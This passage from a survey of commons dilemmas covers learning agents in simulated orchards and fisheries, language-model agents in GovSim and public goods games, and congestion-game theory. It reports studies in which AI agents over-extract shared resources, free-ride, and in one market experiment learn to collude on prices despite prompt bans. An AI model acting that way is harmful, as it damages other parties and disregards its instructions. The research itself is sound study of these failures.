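Later experiments have confirmed the collapse more firmly than the recovery. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the whole sequence with deep Q-learning. They then switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used gradient method that limits how far a policy can move in one update. The PPO agents over-harvested and never recovered, even after prolonged training and under a range of settings. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces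 Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, the baseline learners' collective reward in Harvest also rose sharply, then settled far below its peak. Equality in Harvest stayed high under every method tested, so agents can deplete a commons even when their rewards are fairly equal.

### From four agents to five

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, varied the number of agents. Their Commons Harvest has six apple patches, and a patch regrows as long as one apple remains in it. They trained a single PPO agent, then added players one at a time up to seven and continued training at each stage. They repeated the process five times from different random starts.

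With two to four players, the agents kept the orchard in good condition in all five runs. With five to seven, performance collapsed because the agents quickly ate everything and nothing could regrow. Over-harvesting at first raised the rewards of the agents that did it, but all of them ended up worse off. Willis and colleagues' explanation, which the toy case illustrates, is that with more players, each one's share of the future loss becomes small enough that it gains by over-harvesting.

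The count alone does not prove this. Seven agents can strip six patches faster than four can, whatever their incentives. Learning also gets harder as more agents change their behaviour at the same time. Separating these explanations requires keeping the number of agents fixed and changing something else, which Willis and colleagues also did.

### Clean Up: the polluted river

The other standard environment is Clean Up, where the shared harm is river pollution. Agents receive a reward of 1 for each apple, but the apples grow away from the river that sustains them, where waste collects. Under the usual rules, which *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) describes, apple growth slows in proportion to the waste and stops above a threshold. Each episode starts just past that threshold, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, growth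 stops when pollution reaches 40 percent.

An agent gets no direct reward for cleaning. To clean the river it has to leave the orchard, and the others eat the apples that its work produces. In the default seven-player setting, waste builds up faster than one agent can clean it, so at least two must work at once to make progress. The fourth premise holds almost literally here.

The waste appears by itself, and the agents' mistake is failing to clean the river. Whether that neglect counts as a social cost depends on the alternative it is compared with, as it did with the two warehouse robots. An agent that eats apples all day adds no more pollution than one that stands still, but it leaves the others with fewer apples to pick than if it had done its share of the cleaning.

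Selfish learners clean a little in Clean Up. Willis and colleagues describe a recording in which three of the seven agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had again stopped apples from growing. They saw no collapse in Clean Up as they added players, but they had scaled the growth of both apples and pollution to the number of players, and the agents may still have cleaned too little.

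People face the same conflict in this game. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) reports that groups whose members cleaned more also collected more apples, while individuals who cleaned more tended to collect fewer. Cleaning while others freeload can still be better than having nobody clean. According to *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), exploited agents in both Clean Up and Harvest still earn more than they would if nobody cooperated.

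### Ostrom's objection

The argument does not apply to every group that shares a resource, since many fisheries and irrigation systems have lasted a long time. Elinor Ostrom's field research documented many communities that govern a commons successfully, often without an outside authority. One of her main findings was that long-lasting arrangements have boundary rules, which determine who may take from the resource. Some of these rules also limit when people may take from it, for instance by letting shepherds graze their animals only on certain days. Similarly, participants in a video-game-like laboratory experiment that Perolat and colleagues cite often divided the resource into territories.

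This evidence counts against the claim that a shared resource always ends in ruin. It is weaker evidence against the argument about independent learners, because people in these communities do not satisfy its premises. They talk, bargain, watch each other and punish those who break the rules. Perolat and colleagues' agents can do none of this, except that they can shoot each other. They sometimes kept the orchard alive anyway, which led Perolat and colleagues to suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough, without advanced reasoning. The suggestion is reasonable, but their agents' solution was closer to fighting over territory than to the cooperative management of an irrigation association.

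Some of the rules Ostrom described mainly tell people whose turn it is. If such a rule helps even when nobody's rewards change, then part of the tragedy comes from poor coordination.

### Taking turns without new incentives

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, tested this on a simulated fishery. Each of *N* agents chooses how much effort to put into fishing, between 0 and 1. The catch per unit of effort rises with the stock *s*, and the fish that remain after the harvest *H* reproduce:

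$$s_{t+1} = x \, e^{\,r\left(1 - x/S\right)}, \qquad x = s_t - H_t$$

Here *S* is the level at which an unfished stock settles and *r* is the growth rate. Each agent earns money for its own catch, but a smaller stock harms them all.

When every agent fishes at full effort, the fleet takes a fraction *N*/(2*S*) of the stock at each step. A small stock can grow by a factor of at most *e*^*r*, so it survives only if (1 − *N*/(2*S*))*e*^*r* is greater than 1. For *r* = 1, *S* must exceed about 0.79*N*. The interesting cases are below this threshold, where the fish survive only if the agents hold back. If *S* is *N*/2 or less, a fleet at full effort empties the sea in one step.

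Up to 64 agents learned with PPO. Each saw only its own last effort and last reward and, in half of the comparison, a number that counted up to a fixed limit and started again. The number was unrelated to the fish. The agents couldn't communicate, and their rewards were the same with and without the number.

When the agents could see the number, which served as a signal, the range of stock sizes at which they avoided depletion was 46 percent wider on average. In the difficult cases, groups of 32 or 64 agents avoided depletion only with the signal. In one run with four agents, two fished when the number was odd and the other two when it was even. Without the signal, all four agents in a successful group fished at every step, each with about 40 percent effort. In another run, two agents had a signal with three values. They took turns fishing on two of the values and did not fish on the third.

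Danassis and colleagues also report that total welfare rose by 258 percent on average and by up to 3,306 percent. These percentages can be misleading because a fishery that collapses early earns very little, so almost any improvement produces a large percentage gain. Where fish were abundant, the gain was below 10 percent.

Since the rewards never changed, bad incentives can't have been the only cause of depletion in this fishery. Agents that cannot see the stock or each other will sometimes all fish hard at the same time, and the signal let them avoid this. The rise in total welfare does not show whether a single agent could have earned more by fishing out of turn. The benefit also depended on the algorithm, since Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable policies with deep deterministic policy gradient, with or without the signal.

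### Bad incentives or bad learning?

Several faults in learning can produce an empty orchard that looks like a tragedy of the commons. A short horizon is an obvious candidate. In the toy case, if the damage arrives 50 steps late and the discount factor is 0.99, the 4.5 units count as about 2.7, and an agent gains by over-harvesting once three agents share the orchard. With a delay of 150 steps, even a sole user would take the extra unit.

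The single-agent experiments are evidence against short horizons as the main cause. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, and one agent did better than any larger group in Willis and colleagues' orchard. *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. A population of short-sighted types makes the resource level fluctuate, which lowers average profits below those of an ordinary tragedy of the commons. Types that look ahead can remove this extra loss but not the tragedy itself.

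Another possible explanation is that agents explore too little to discover restraint, as Caftory and colleagues suggest for their PPO agents. PPO learns from what its current policy does, so once everyone is greedy, the agents see only stripped orchards. That may well explain why they never recovered, but it is a weaker explanation of the collapse itself. In Willis and colleagues' experiment, the groups of five abandoned restraint even though they started from policies that had kept the orchard healthy with four players.

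Faulty credit assignment, where an agent fails to connect a delayed reward with the action that caused it, is the hardest explanation to rule out from the outcome alone. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* reports that learners that considered only profit harvested neither sustainably nor profitably. Their low profits could result from poor learning, but a real tragedy of the commons also lowers everyone's profits.

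Willis and colleagues found a clear case of the problem in Externality Mushrooms, a game for five agents. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1. Eating a green one gives 2, split equally among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and over time eating green gives even a selfish agent more reward. PPO agents that trained with all five players from the start ate almost only red mushrooms and got little reward. Agents that started alone, when a green mushroom gave them the full 2, learned to eat green and kept doing so as others joined. Any one of the agents that ate red would have gained by switching to green, so their poor outcome was not a true social dilemma, although it looked like one.

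The best evidence here for separating the two explanations comes from changing the rewards. Making the agents share their rewards slightly reduced total welfare in Externality Mushrooms but helped a lot in Commons Harvest. Willis and colleagues took the seven agents that had learned to ruin the orchard and gradually reduced the share of its own reward that each one kept, splitting the rest equally among the other six. When each agent kept 46 percent, the group averaged 208 apples per episode, and at 29 percent it averaged 540. The number of agents, the orchard and the algorithm stayed the same. Sharing also makes credit assignment harder, because an agent's reward then depends more on what others do, yet the harvest still rose. This is good evidence that bad incentives caused most of the collapse.

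The toy case overestimates how much of their reward the agents in the same experiment could keep and still cooperate. With seven agents and *c* = 4.5, the toy agents would hold back once each kept less than 4.5/7 of its reward, about 64 percent. The agents in the experiment did so only when the share was closer to 30 percent. Part of the gap may come from their greedy starting point. Seven agents that had first learned the game alone cooperated while keeping a somewhat larger share, though not when they kept all of their reward.

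Even with rewards that favoured restraint, the seven agents together collected less than a single agent did alone. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating. They note that with fully shared rewards, all seven would have been better off if one had harvested using the policy it learned on its own while the other six stood idle in a corner.

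## Shared resources and language-model agents

The agents in the simulated orchards started without knowing the value of an apple, whereas an agent built on a large language model, such as GPT-4, has already been trained on vast amounts of text. The experimenter describes the commons in words, and the agent replies with the amount it will take.

Two premises of the argument about independent learners still hold for language-model agents because they describe the environment: whoever catches a fish keeps it, and everyone shares the damage. The other two change. A language-model agent does not learn from its own return by trial and error, so playing the game does not gradually train it to take more. Whether it acts selfishly depends on its earlier training and its instructions. The premise that no single agent can save the stock is also weaker, because agents that can talk may agree to hold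 back together, although nothing forces them to keep the agreement.

### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built the standard test, a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running the same model, share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery scenario, each agent privately chooses its catch for the month, the catches become public, and the agents discuss them. In the pasture scenario they choose how many sheep to graze, and each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month. In the pollution scenario they run factories, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1 percent of a shared river. All three follow the same rule, where *h* is the stock and *H* the total amount taken:

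$$h_{t+1} = \min\left(100,\; 2\,(h_t - H_t)\right)$$

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A full lake of 100 tons can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12, the stock drops to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month the agents can empty the lake.

A selfish agent has a reason to take more than 10 tons. One extra ton leaves the lake 2 tons short the next month. If the group then restores the stock by cutting its catch by 2 tons, shared equally among its members, the agent has gained 1 ton and lost 0.4, while the group has a net loss of 1 ton.

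Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all released by mid-2024, with five runs of each scenario. Five of the 13 models in their main results kept the resource going for all 12 months at least once:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
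| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

Four of the other eight models used up the resource in the first month of every run. Their agents got an average of 20 units each, compared with 120 each in a group that takes a total of 50 units every month.

When Piatti and colleagues removed discussions between agents for the four models with the highest survival rates, over-use rose by 22 percent. Most of the talk was about negotiating limits and sharing information, and only about 1 percent fell into a category that covered excuses and punishment.

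Adding a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, helped even more. Average survival rose by 4 months and each agent's total by 29 units. Piatti and colleagues based the sentence on a moral test, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, already calculated for the current stock, so not having to work out the limit may have helped them as much as the moral reasoning did.

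Weak reasoning probably caused many of the collapses, since an agent that knowingly took too much for its own gain would have no reason to stop when it learned the limit. When the models were asked to choose a catch on their own, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Those that did better on this test also lasted longer in the game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which describes a version of the game with unequal power, also attributes most GovSim failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

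Selfish goals still harm the group. In a further test with GPT-4o, four agents had three months to develop sustainable habits before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and the average gain from 66.0 to 34.8 units. In one of the better runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

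### Newer models and reasoning

The problem persists in newer models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them in a modified GovSim fishery: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two Qwen 3.5 models, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 3. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, and it starved and dropped out if its savings could not cover a shortfall. A full lake could supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 that five agents needed. Even so, without binding rules, only 72.5 percent of the 40 runs reached the twelfth round with at least one agent left, and only 52.5 percent reached it without any agent starving. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3 percent, which comes from three scenarios in which agents needed no minimum catch.

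In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering, did worse than other models in a public goods game. One would expect them to do better if poor reasoning had caused the early failures. Seven agents played 15 rounds without talking. In each round an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven in one pool, each token contributed returned about 0.23 to the contributor and 1.6 to the group. Agents could also choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without such sanctions.

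| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People contributed 18.3 in the earlier experiment on which the game is based. All five reasoning entries contributed less than the four conventional models, but the two kinds of model differ in ways other than reasoning. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more on average, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning itself makes models selfish.

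Asking a model to think step by step can make it cooperate less. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared the same models with and without this instruction in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate fell from 100 percent to 1 percent when it was asked to reason before choosing. However, Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas with or without reasoning turned on.

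The same experiments give reason to distrust any single result. Bin Tareaf tested 12 fairly small models with publicly available weights. In a four-player public goods game, eight of the 11 models with enough data began by contributing about half their endowment, as people do. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but seven of the 11 models contributed more by the end, and only one contributed less. In the prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

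Agents may show restraint for reasons unrelated to the dilemma. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), Claude agents took very little from a shared resource, sacrificing their own solvency, even though one agent's extraction could not affect another's outcome in that environment. Such an agent would look cooperative in GovSim, but its restraint would be little evidence of how it weighs its own gain against other agents' losses.

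### Punishments, laws and contracts

Punishment can reduce cooperation among these agents. In human experiments, letting people pay to punish others tends to raise contributions. When Bin Tareaf gave the models this option, final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. The models that spent most on punishment had the largest declines. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, o3-mini at high effort earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would earn if none contributed. It also had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model, which may explain its low earnings.

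Rehm let the agents write their own laws. After each harvest, they held a discussion and could propose a law as a short computer program. A checker tried the program on a copy of the game, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round. Laws could cap catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel a member.

With plenty of fish, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5 percent without laws to 75.0 percent with them. That gain is suggestive at best, because it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (p = 0.21). In a second version, the lake shrank until the supply over the whole game barely met the needs of five agents, and the share was 5 percent with or without laws.

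In the harshest version, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents. Laws raised the share from zero to 2.5 percent, or one run in 40. The agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely voted for it. When Rehm replayed one such law on a fixed ballot, it passed 8 percent of the time if the preview named the agent to be expelled and 55 percent if the expulsion came later. Starting the group with a common fund of 100 units raised the share to 27.5 percent, mostly because the agents passed laws to share the money and kept all five members.

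In this last version, no pattern of harvesting could feed every agent, so it is not a pure tragedy of the commons. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) therefore calculates what a planner choosing for the whole group could sustain and compares the agents' behaviour with that. The 5 percent result is more troubling because careful saving could have kept all five agents going.

Tewolde describes a broader comparison called CoopEval, in which six models played one another and made more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 means the outcome when everyone defects, and 1 the cooperative outcome. Across four social dilemmas, the models averaged:

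| What the experimenters added | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.072 |
| A record of each partner's recent behaviour | 0.321 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.587 |
| A mediator that could act for those who delegated to it | 0.695 |
| Contracts with payments that depended on actions | 0.801 |

In theory, all of these additions can make cooperation stable among selfish players, so the differences reflect how well the models used the versions tested. Adding the records of partners' earlier partners lowered the reputation score to 0.227, perhaps because the models interpreted so much history poorly. Tewolde also simulated users copying the models that earn most. The score without any mechanism fell to 0.021, while the scores for repetition, mediation and contracts rose above 0.99.

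### Better rules or better models?

Alignment usually means training a model to behave as its designers and users intend. In a 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that models aligned one by one can still cause collective harm when they share tools, computing power or codebases. Researchers should therefore, they argue, test a model together with the institution it works in, meaning the group's rules and the ways of enforcing them. They focus on sanctions but do not call for more punishment. They want sanctions to be understandable to agents, legitimate, proportionate and reversible after a mistake. Bin Tareaf's results show why those conditions matter.

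A price-fixing experiment in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the argument. Agents selling goods in a simulated market learned to collude, and banning collusion in their prompts did not reliably reduce it. The experiment also gives a reason not to treat cooperation as the goal, since sellers who collude are cooperating at their customers' expense.

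Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the position paper, present the main challenge in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They accept that rules are necessary but argue that they are not sufficient, because no rule can distinguish every situation that matters. Suppose a regulator cannot verify whether a fishing year is good or bad, so it sets one quota for both. A low quota leaves fish uncaught unnecessarily in good years, and a high one lets selfish agents deplete the stock in bad years. Agents that care about one another can fish below a high quota when they see that the year is bad.

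Huang and colleagues model such an agent as maximising its own payoff plus a weight λ times total welfare:

$$u_i + \lambda \sum_j u_j$$

When one of the 100 commuters drives, the first term rises by 8 and the sum falls by 91, so any λ above 8/91, about 0.09, is enough to make that commuter walk. Huang and colleagues prove that selfish agents fall short of the highest possible welfare whenever the available rules are too coarse, meaning that under every rule there are some situations in which no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium. The loss follows almost directly from this assumption, so the importance of the result depends on how often rules are that coarse. They acknowledge that the result fails if contracts can cover everything, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome.

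They also tested the idea in GovSim, where prosocial agents survived more often and collected more than selfish ones with every model and type of contract tried. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) likewise emphasize how developers build agents. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, they argue that a system trained to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback is unlikely to cooperate, however capable it becomes, because deploying such systems changes the world they act in.

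Tewolde replies to such proposals that nobody controls every agent in an open system. Some users will leave out the moral instructions, and the instructions may not survive pressure to earn more. Huang and colleagues concede that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones unless agents can verify one another's dispositions. The GovSim newcomer shows how much one selfish agent can harm a group. Rules seem safer to rely on when agents have many owners, while prosocial training seems more promising when one company controls all of them.

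### Deployed agents

All these results come from simulations, not from measurements of deployed agents depleting a real shared resource. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes the danger through hypothetical cases. In one, many agents call the same online service because none has a reason to limit its calls. In another, agents that manage energy systems draw on the same reservoir.

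Cooperation could be harder in deployment than in GovSim. GovSim's agents all ran on one model, knew the size of the stock and saw every catch after each round. Agents from different companies may not know which models the others run on, how much of the resource is left or how much each agent has taken.

The two hypothetical cases also involve different kinds of harm. Water taken from a reservoir today is unavailable tomorrow, like fish taken from the lake. An overloaded online service usually recovers once the requests stop, so its users mainly lose time, like drivers on a crowded road.

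## Traffic: the cost each driver adds for the others

Congestion clears by the next morning, so traffic lacks the delayed damage that complicates fisheries and orchards. In simple road networks, one can calculate exactly how much each driver delays the others, which gives a benchmark for learning agents.

### Pigou's two roads

Pigou illustrated this kind of harm in 1920 with a choice between two roads. In a modern version, 1,000 drivers have to get from A to B. A wide road always takes 1 minute. A narrow road takes *x*/1000 minutes when *x* drivers use it, so it is faster when it is quiet.

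The narrow road is faster than the wide one unless all 1,000 drivers take it, in which case both roads take 1 minute. Selfish drivers therefore take it whatever the others do, and together they spend 1,000 minutes, as much as if the narrow road did not exist.

If *x* drivers take the narrow road and the rest take the wide one, the total travel time in minutes is

$$\frac{x^2}{1000} + (1000 - x)$$

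Total travel time is lowest at *x* = 500, when the drivers on the narrow road spend 250 minutes between them and those on the wide road spend 500, for a total of 750. Compared with the selfish outcome, 500 people save half a minute each and nobody's trip takes longer.

The even split does not last, because anyone on the wide road can save time by switching. Each switch adds 1/1000 of a minute to the trip of every driver already on the narrow road. The table gives the effects in minutes:

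| Drivers already on the narrow road | Time the newcomer saves | Time the others lose | Change in total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0 | −0.999 |
| 250 | 0.749 | 0.250 | −0.499 |
| 500 | 0.499 | 0.500 | +0.001 |
| 750 | 0.249 | 0.750 | +0.501 |
| 999 | 0 | 0.999 | +0.999 |

The social cost of the switch is the time the other drivers lose. At the best split, they lose half a minute, about as much as the newcomer saves. Beyond that point they lose more than the newcomer saves, but drivers keep switching because they feel only their own saving.

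A toll worth half a minute on the narrow road fixes this. With 500 drivers on it, the trip takes half a minute and the toll adds the equivalent of another half, which matches the one-minute trip on the wide road. If more drivers join, the narrow road becomes the worse choice and some leave. The toll is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. An algorithm can also learn such charges from experience.

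The toll by itself makes no driver better off. Each driver still loses 1 minute in travel time and toll combined, and the value of the 250 minutes saved goes to whoever collects the toll. If the collector divides the revenue equally among all 1,000 drivers, each gains the equivalent of a quarter of a minute. The calculation assumes that every driver values a minute equally and that the collector knows how delay grows with traffic.

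### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For Pigou's roads it is 1,000/750, or 4/3. A value of 1 means that the total cost at equilibrium is as low as possible, even though each driver chooses selfishly.

When delay grows linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of it, no network has a higher price of anarchy than Pigou's example. The price of anarchy is then at most 4/3, whatever the network's shape (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019, *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*). Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved this bound, and a short version of the argument takes two steps.

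Let *f*ₑ be the traffic on road *e* at equilibrium and *g*ₑ the traffic on it under the best assignment. The delay on the road is *c*ₑ(*x*) = *a*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ, where neither constant is negative. At equilibrium every driver is on a quickest route. If the delays stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, moving the drivers to the best assignment could therefore not save any time:

$$\sum_e f_e\, c_e(f_e) \le \sum_e g_e\, c_e(f_e)$$

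The delays would not really stay frozen, so the right-hand side differs from the true cost of the best assignment. On each road the difference is *a*ₑ*g*ₑ(*f*ₑ − *g*ₑ). The product *g*(*f* − *g*) is largest when *g* is half of *f*, so the difference is at most *a*ₑ*f*ₑ²/4, which is no more than a quarter of that road's equilibrium cost. Writing *C*(*f*) and *C*(*g*) for the two total costs,

$$C(f) \le C(g) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,C(f), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C(f) \le \tfrac{4}{3}\,C(g)$$

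Pigou's network reaches the limit because the best assignment puts exactly half the equilibrium traffic on the narrow road.

Linear delay is a strong assumption. Suppose the narrow road takes (*x*/1000)⁸ minutes, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full. Everyone still takes it, and the total is still 1,000 minutes. The best assignment would send about 760 drivers down it, at 0.11 minutes each, and the total for all drivers would be about 325 minutes. The price of anarchy is then 3.08, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises.

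The bound also loosens when each driver is a noticeable part of the traffic, rising to 5/2 for linear delays. Chotibut and colleagues illustrate the extra loss with two drivers and two identical roads, where the delay equals the number of cars on the road. If the drivers take different roads, each has a cost of 1. If each picks a road at random, which is also an equilibrium, the average cost is 1.5. With *N* drivers, the ratio of the random cost to the best cost is 1 + 1/*N*. This loss comes from poor coordination and, unlike the loss on Pigou's roads, nearly vanishes when there are many drivers.

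### Braess's paradox

Adding a road can make every driver's trip longer. Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968, and *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) uses a version with 100 drivers. The upper route has a narrow link, which takes *x*/100 minutes when *x* drivers use it, followed by a wide link that always takes 1 minute. The lower route has the same two kinds of link in the opposite order. Fifty drivers take each route, and every trip lasts 1.5 minutes.

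Now someone opens a shortcut that takes no time and joins the two narrow links. A driver who leaves the upper route for the shortcut travels for 0.50 + 0.51 = 1.01 minutes and saves 0.49. The 50 drivers on the lower route each lose 0.01 minutes, a total of 0.50. So the first driver to use the shortcut adds almost nothing to total travel time, as on Pigou's roads at the even split.

A narrow link never takes longer than a wide one, so the other drivers take the shortcut too. Once all 100 use it, both narrow links take a full minute and every trip lasts 2 minutes. Switching back to an old route saves no time, because it would now take 2 minutes as well. Total travel time rises from 150 to 200 minutes, again a ratio of 4/3. Closing the shortcut would restore the 1.5-minute trips. A toll worth half a minute on each narrow link would also remove the shortcut's advantage.

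### Learners with little regret

These bounds describe equilibria, which independent learners may never reach. Fortunately, the argument works with a weaker condition called low regret. An agent's regret after *T* days is its total cost minus the cost of the best single route it could have taken every day:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a_t) - \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t(a)$$

Here *a*ₜ is the route it took on day *t* and *c*ₜ(*a*) is the delay on route *a* that day. A no-regret learner's average regret per day shrinks towards zero. It may keep changing routes forever, as long as taking the same route every day would not have given it a noticeably lower average delay.

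Avrim Blum, Eyal Even-Dar and Katrina Ligett showed that the bounds for large populations hold if every driver learns in this way. Roughgarden later gave a general reason, known as smoothness. The proof of the 4/3 bound uses the equilibrium only once, to show that drivers cannot save time by moving to their routes in the best assignment. No-regret learners satisfy the same inequality on average over many days, apart from an error that shrinks. The remaining algebra concerns the shape of the delay functions and holds on every single day. More generally, a delay function is smooth if, for all amounts of traffic *f* and *g*,

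$$g\,c(f) \le \lambda\, g\,c(g) + \mu\, f\,c(f)$$

with μ below 1. The average total cost is then at most λ/(1 − μ) times the lowest possible. Linear delays satisfy the inequality with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, which gives 4/3 again.

The result is reassuring because it holds even if learning never converges, but it requires regret to be small, and reaching that point can take a long time.

### When everyone corrects at once

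Chotibut and colleagues studied a large population choosing between two routes. The drivers use multiplicative weights, a common no-regret method. After each round, a driver multiplies the probability of each route by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's delay and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The learning rate is ε. If *xₙ* is the share of drivers on route 1 in round *n*, the next share is

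$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n}{x_n + (1 - x_n)\,e^{\,a(x_n - b)}}$$

The constant *b* is the share of traffic on route 1 at equilibrium. The constant *a* measures how strongly the population reacts. In suitable units, *a* equals the total traffic *N* times ln(1/(1 − ε)), so heavier traffic has the same effect as faster learning.

When the two routes are identical, *b* = 0.5. If 60 percent of drivers start on route 1 and *a* = 4, that share falls to 50.1 percent in one round. If *a* = 20, it falls to 17 percent, then rises to 99 percent and falls to 1 percent. From then on, nearly all drivers switch routes together every round. The even split is stable only while *a* is below 8. At a learning rate of 1 percent, total traffic must therefore stay below about 796 units. A lower learning rate raises that limit but does not remove it.

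In this network the price of anarchy is 1, because the equilibrium is also the best assignment. But when all drivers take the same route, their delay is twice what it would be at an even split. Chotibut and colleagues prove that, from almost every starting point, the average delay approaches this worst value as the population grows.

The no-regret bound does not rule this out, because these drivers have a lot of regret. Suppose the delay on a route equals the share of drivers on it. Drivers who alternate together face a delay of 1 every day. A driver who stayed on the same route would face delays of 1 and 0 on alternate days, averaging 0.5. Reducing the learning rate over time eventually shrinks the regret, but Chotibut and colleagues argue that, with many drivers, the guarantee may take effect only after a very long period of high delays, and never if the population keeps growing quickly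 enough.

Average traffic counts would hide the problem, because the average share on each route converges over time to exactly the equilibrium share, even while daily traffic swings from one route to the other. If the equilibrium split is uneven, heavy enough traffic makes the daily shares chaotic, meaning nearly identical starting points can lead to very different sequences.

The model makes overshooting easy because all drivers learn the delay on both routes and revise their choices at the same moment. Drivers who revised their choices on different days would probably overshoot less. Chotibut and colleagues extend the results to more routes, curved delay functions and populations of differing drivers, so the instability doesn't depend on having two identical roads.

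### Q-learners that beat the equilibrium

Instability can also help. Carissimo and colleagues had 100 Q-learners choose among the three routes in Braess's network for 100,000 rounds, and repeated each setting 40 times. The agents could not see one another's choices, and each picked a route at random 1 percent of the time.

Trip times in these runs often moved in cycles, slowly rising towards the equilibrium of 2 minutes, then suddenly falling towards the best possible 1.5. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to outdated estimates. When the shortcut fills up, agents come to expect longer trips on it, but their estimates for the other routes stay the same, so many agents leave the shortcut at about the same time. Agents who later try it find it fast again, and traffic gradually returns to it.

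Average travel times were shorter in the cycles than at equilibrium, and shortest when agents learned fast, with learning rates of about 0.6 to 0.8. When agents also received up-to-date feedback on the routes they had not taken, the cycles could disappear and traffic settle at the equilibrium, so in this network better information could make the average trip slower.

The two experiments don't conflict, because the equilibrium is the best outcome on two identical roads and the worst in Braess's network. Any swing away from equilibrium therefore adds travel time on the identical roads but can only reduce it in Braess's network.

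This gain is hard to sustain because choosing the learning rate is itself a social dilemma, in which each designer has a reason to deviate. If all the other agents use a learning rate of 0.6, an agent with a rate of about 0.01 travels faster than they do. Carissimo and colleagues found no common setting that every designer would want to keep. When designers choose different settings, the agents do little or no better than at the equilibrium.

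### Competing route controllers

Drivers increasingly let a navigation service choose their route, and an operator of driverless cars could choose routes for a whole fleet. Either kind of route controller has a reason to limit congestion, because some of the people it delays are its own customers. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (Roman and Turrini, 2021) analyses controllers that each minimise the total travel time of the vehicles assigned to them.

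On Pigou's roads, a single controller counts all of the harm and sends 500 drivers each way. With *k* controllers of equal size, each owns only 1/*k* of the vehicles that an extra car delays. It therefore keeps adding cars to the narrow road until

$$\frac{x}{1000} + \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{x}{1000} = 1$$

which gives *x* = 1000*k*/(*k* + 1). The results are:

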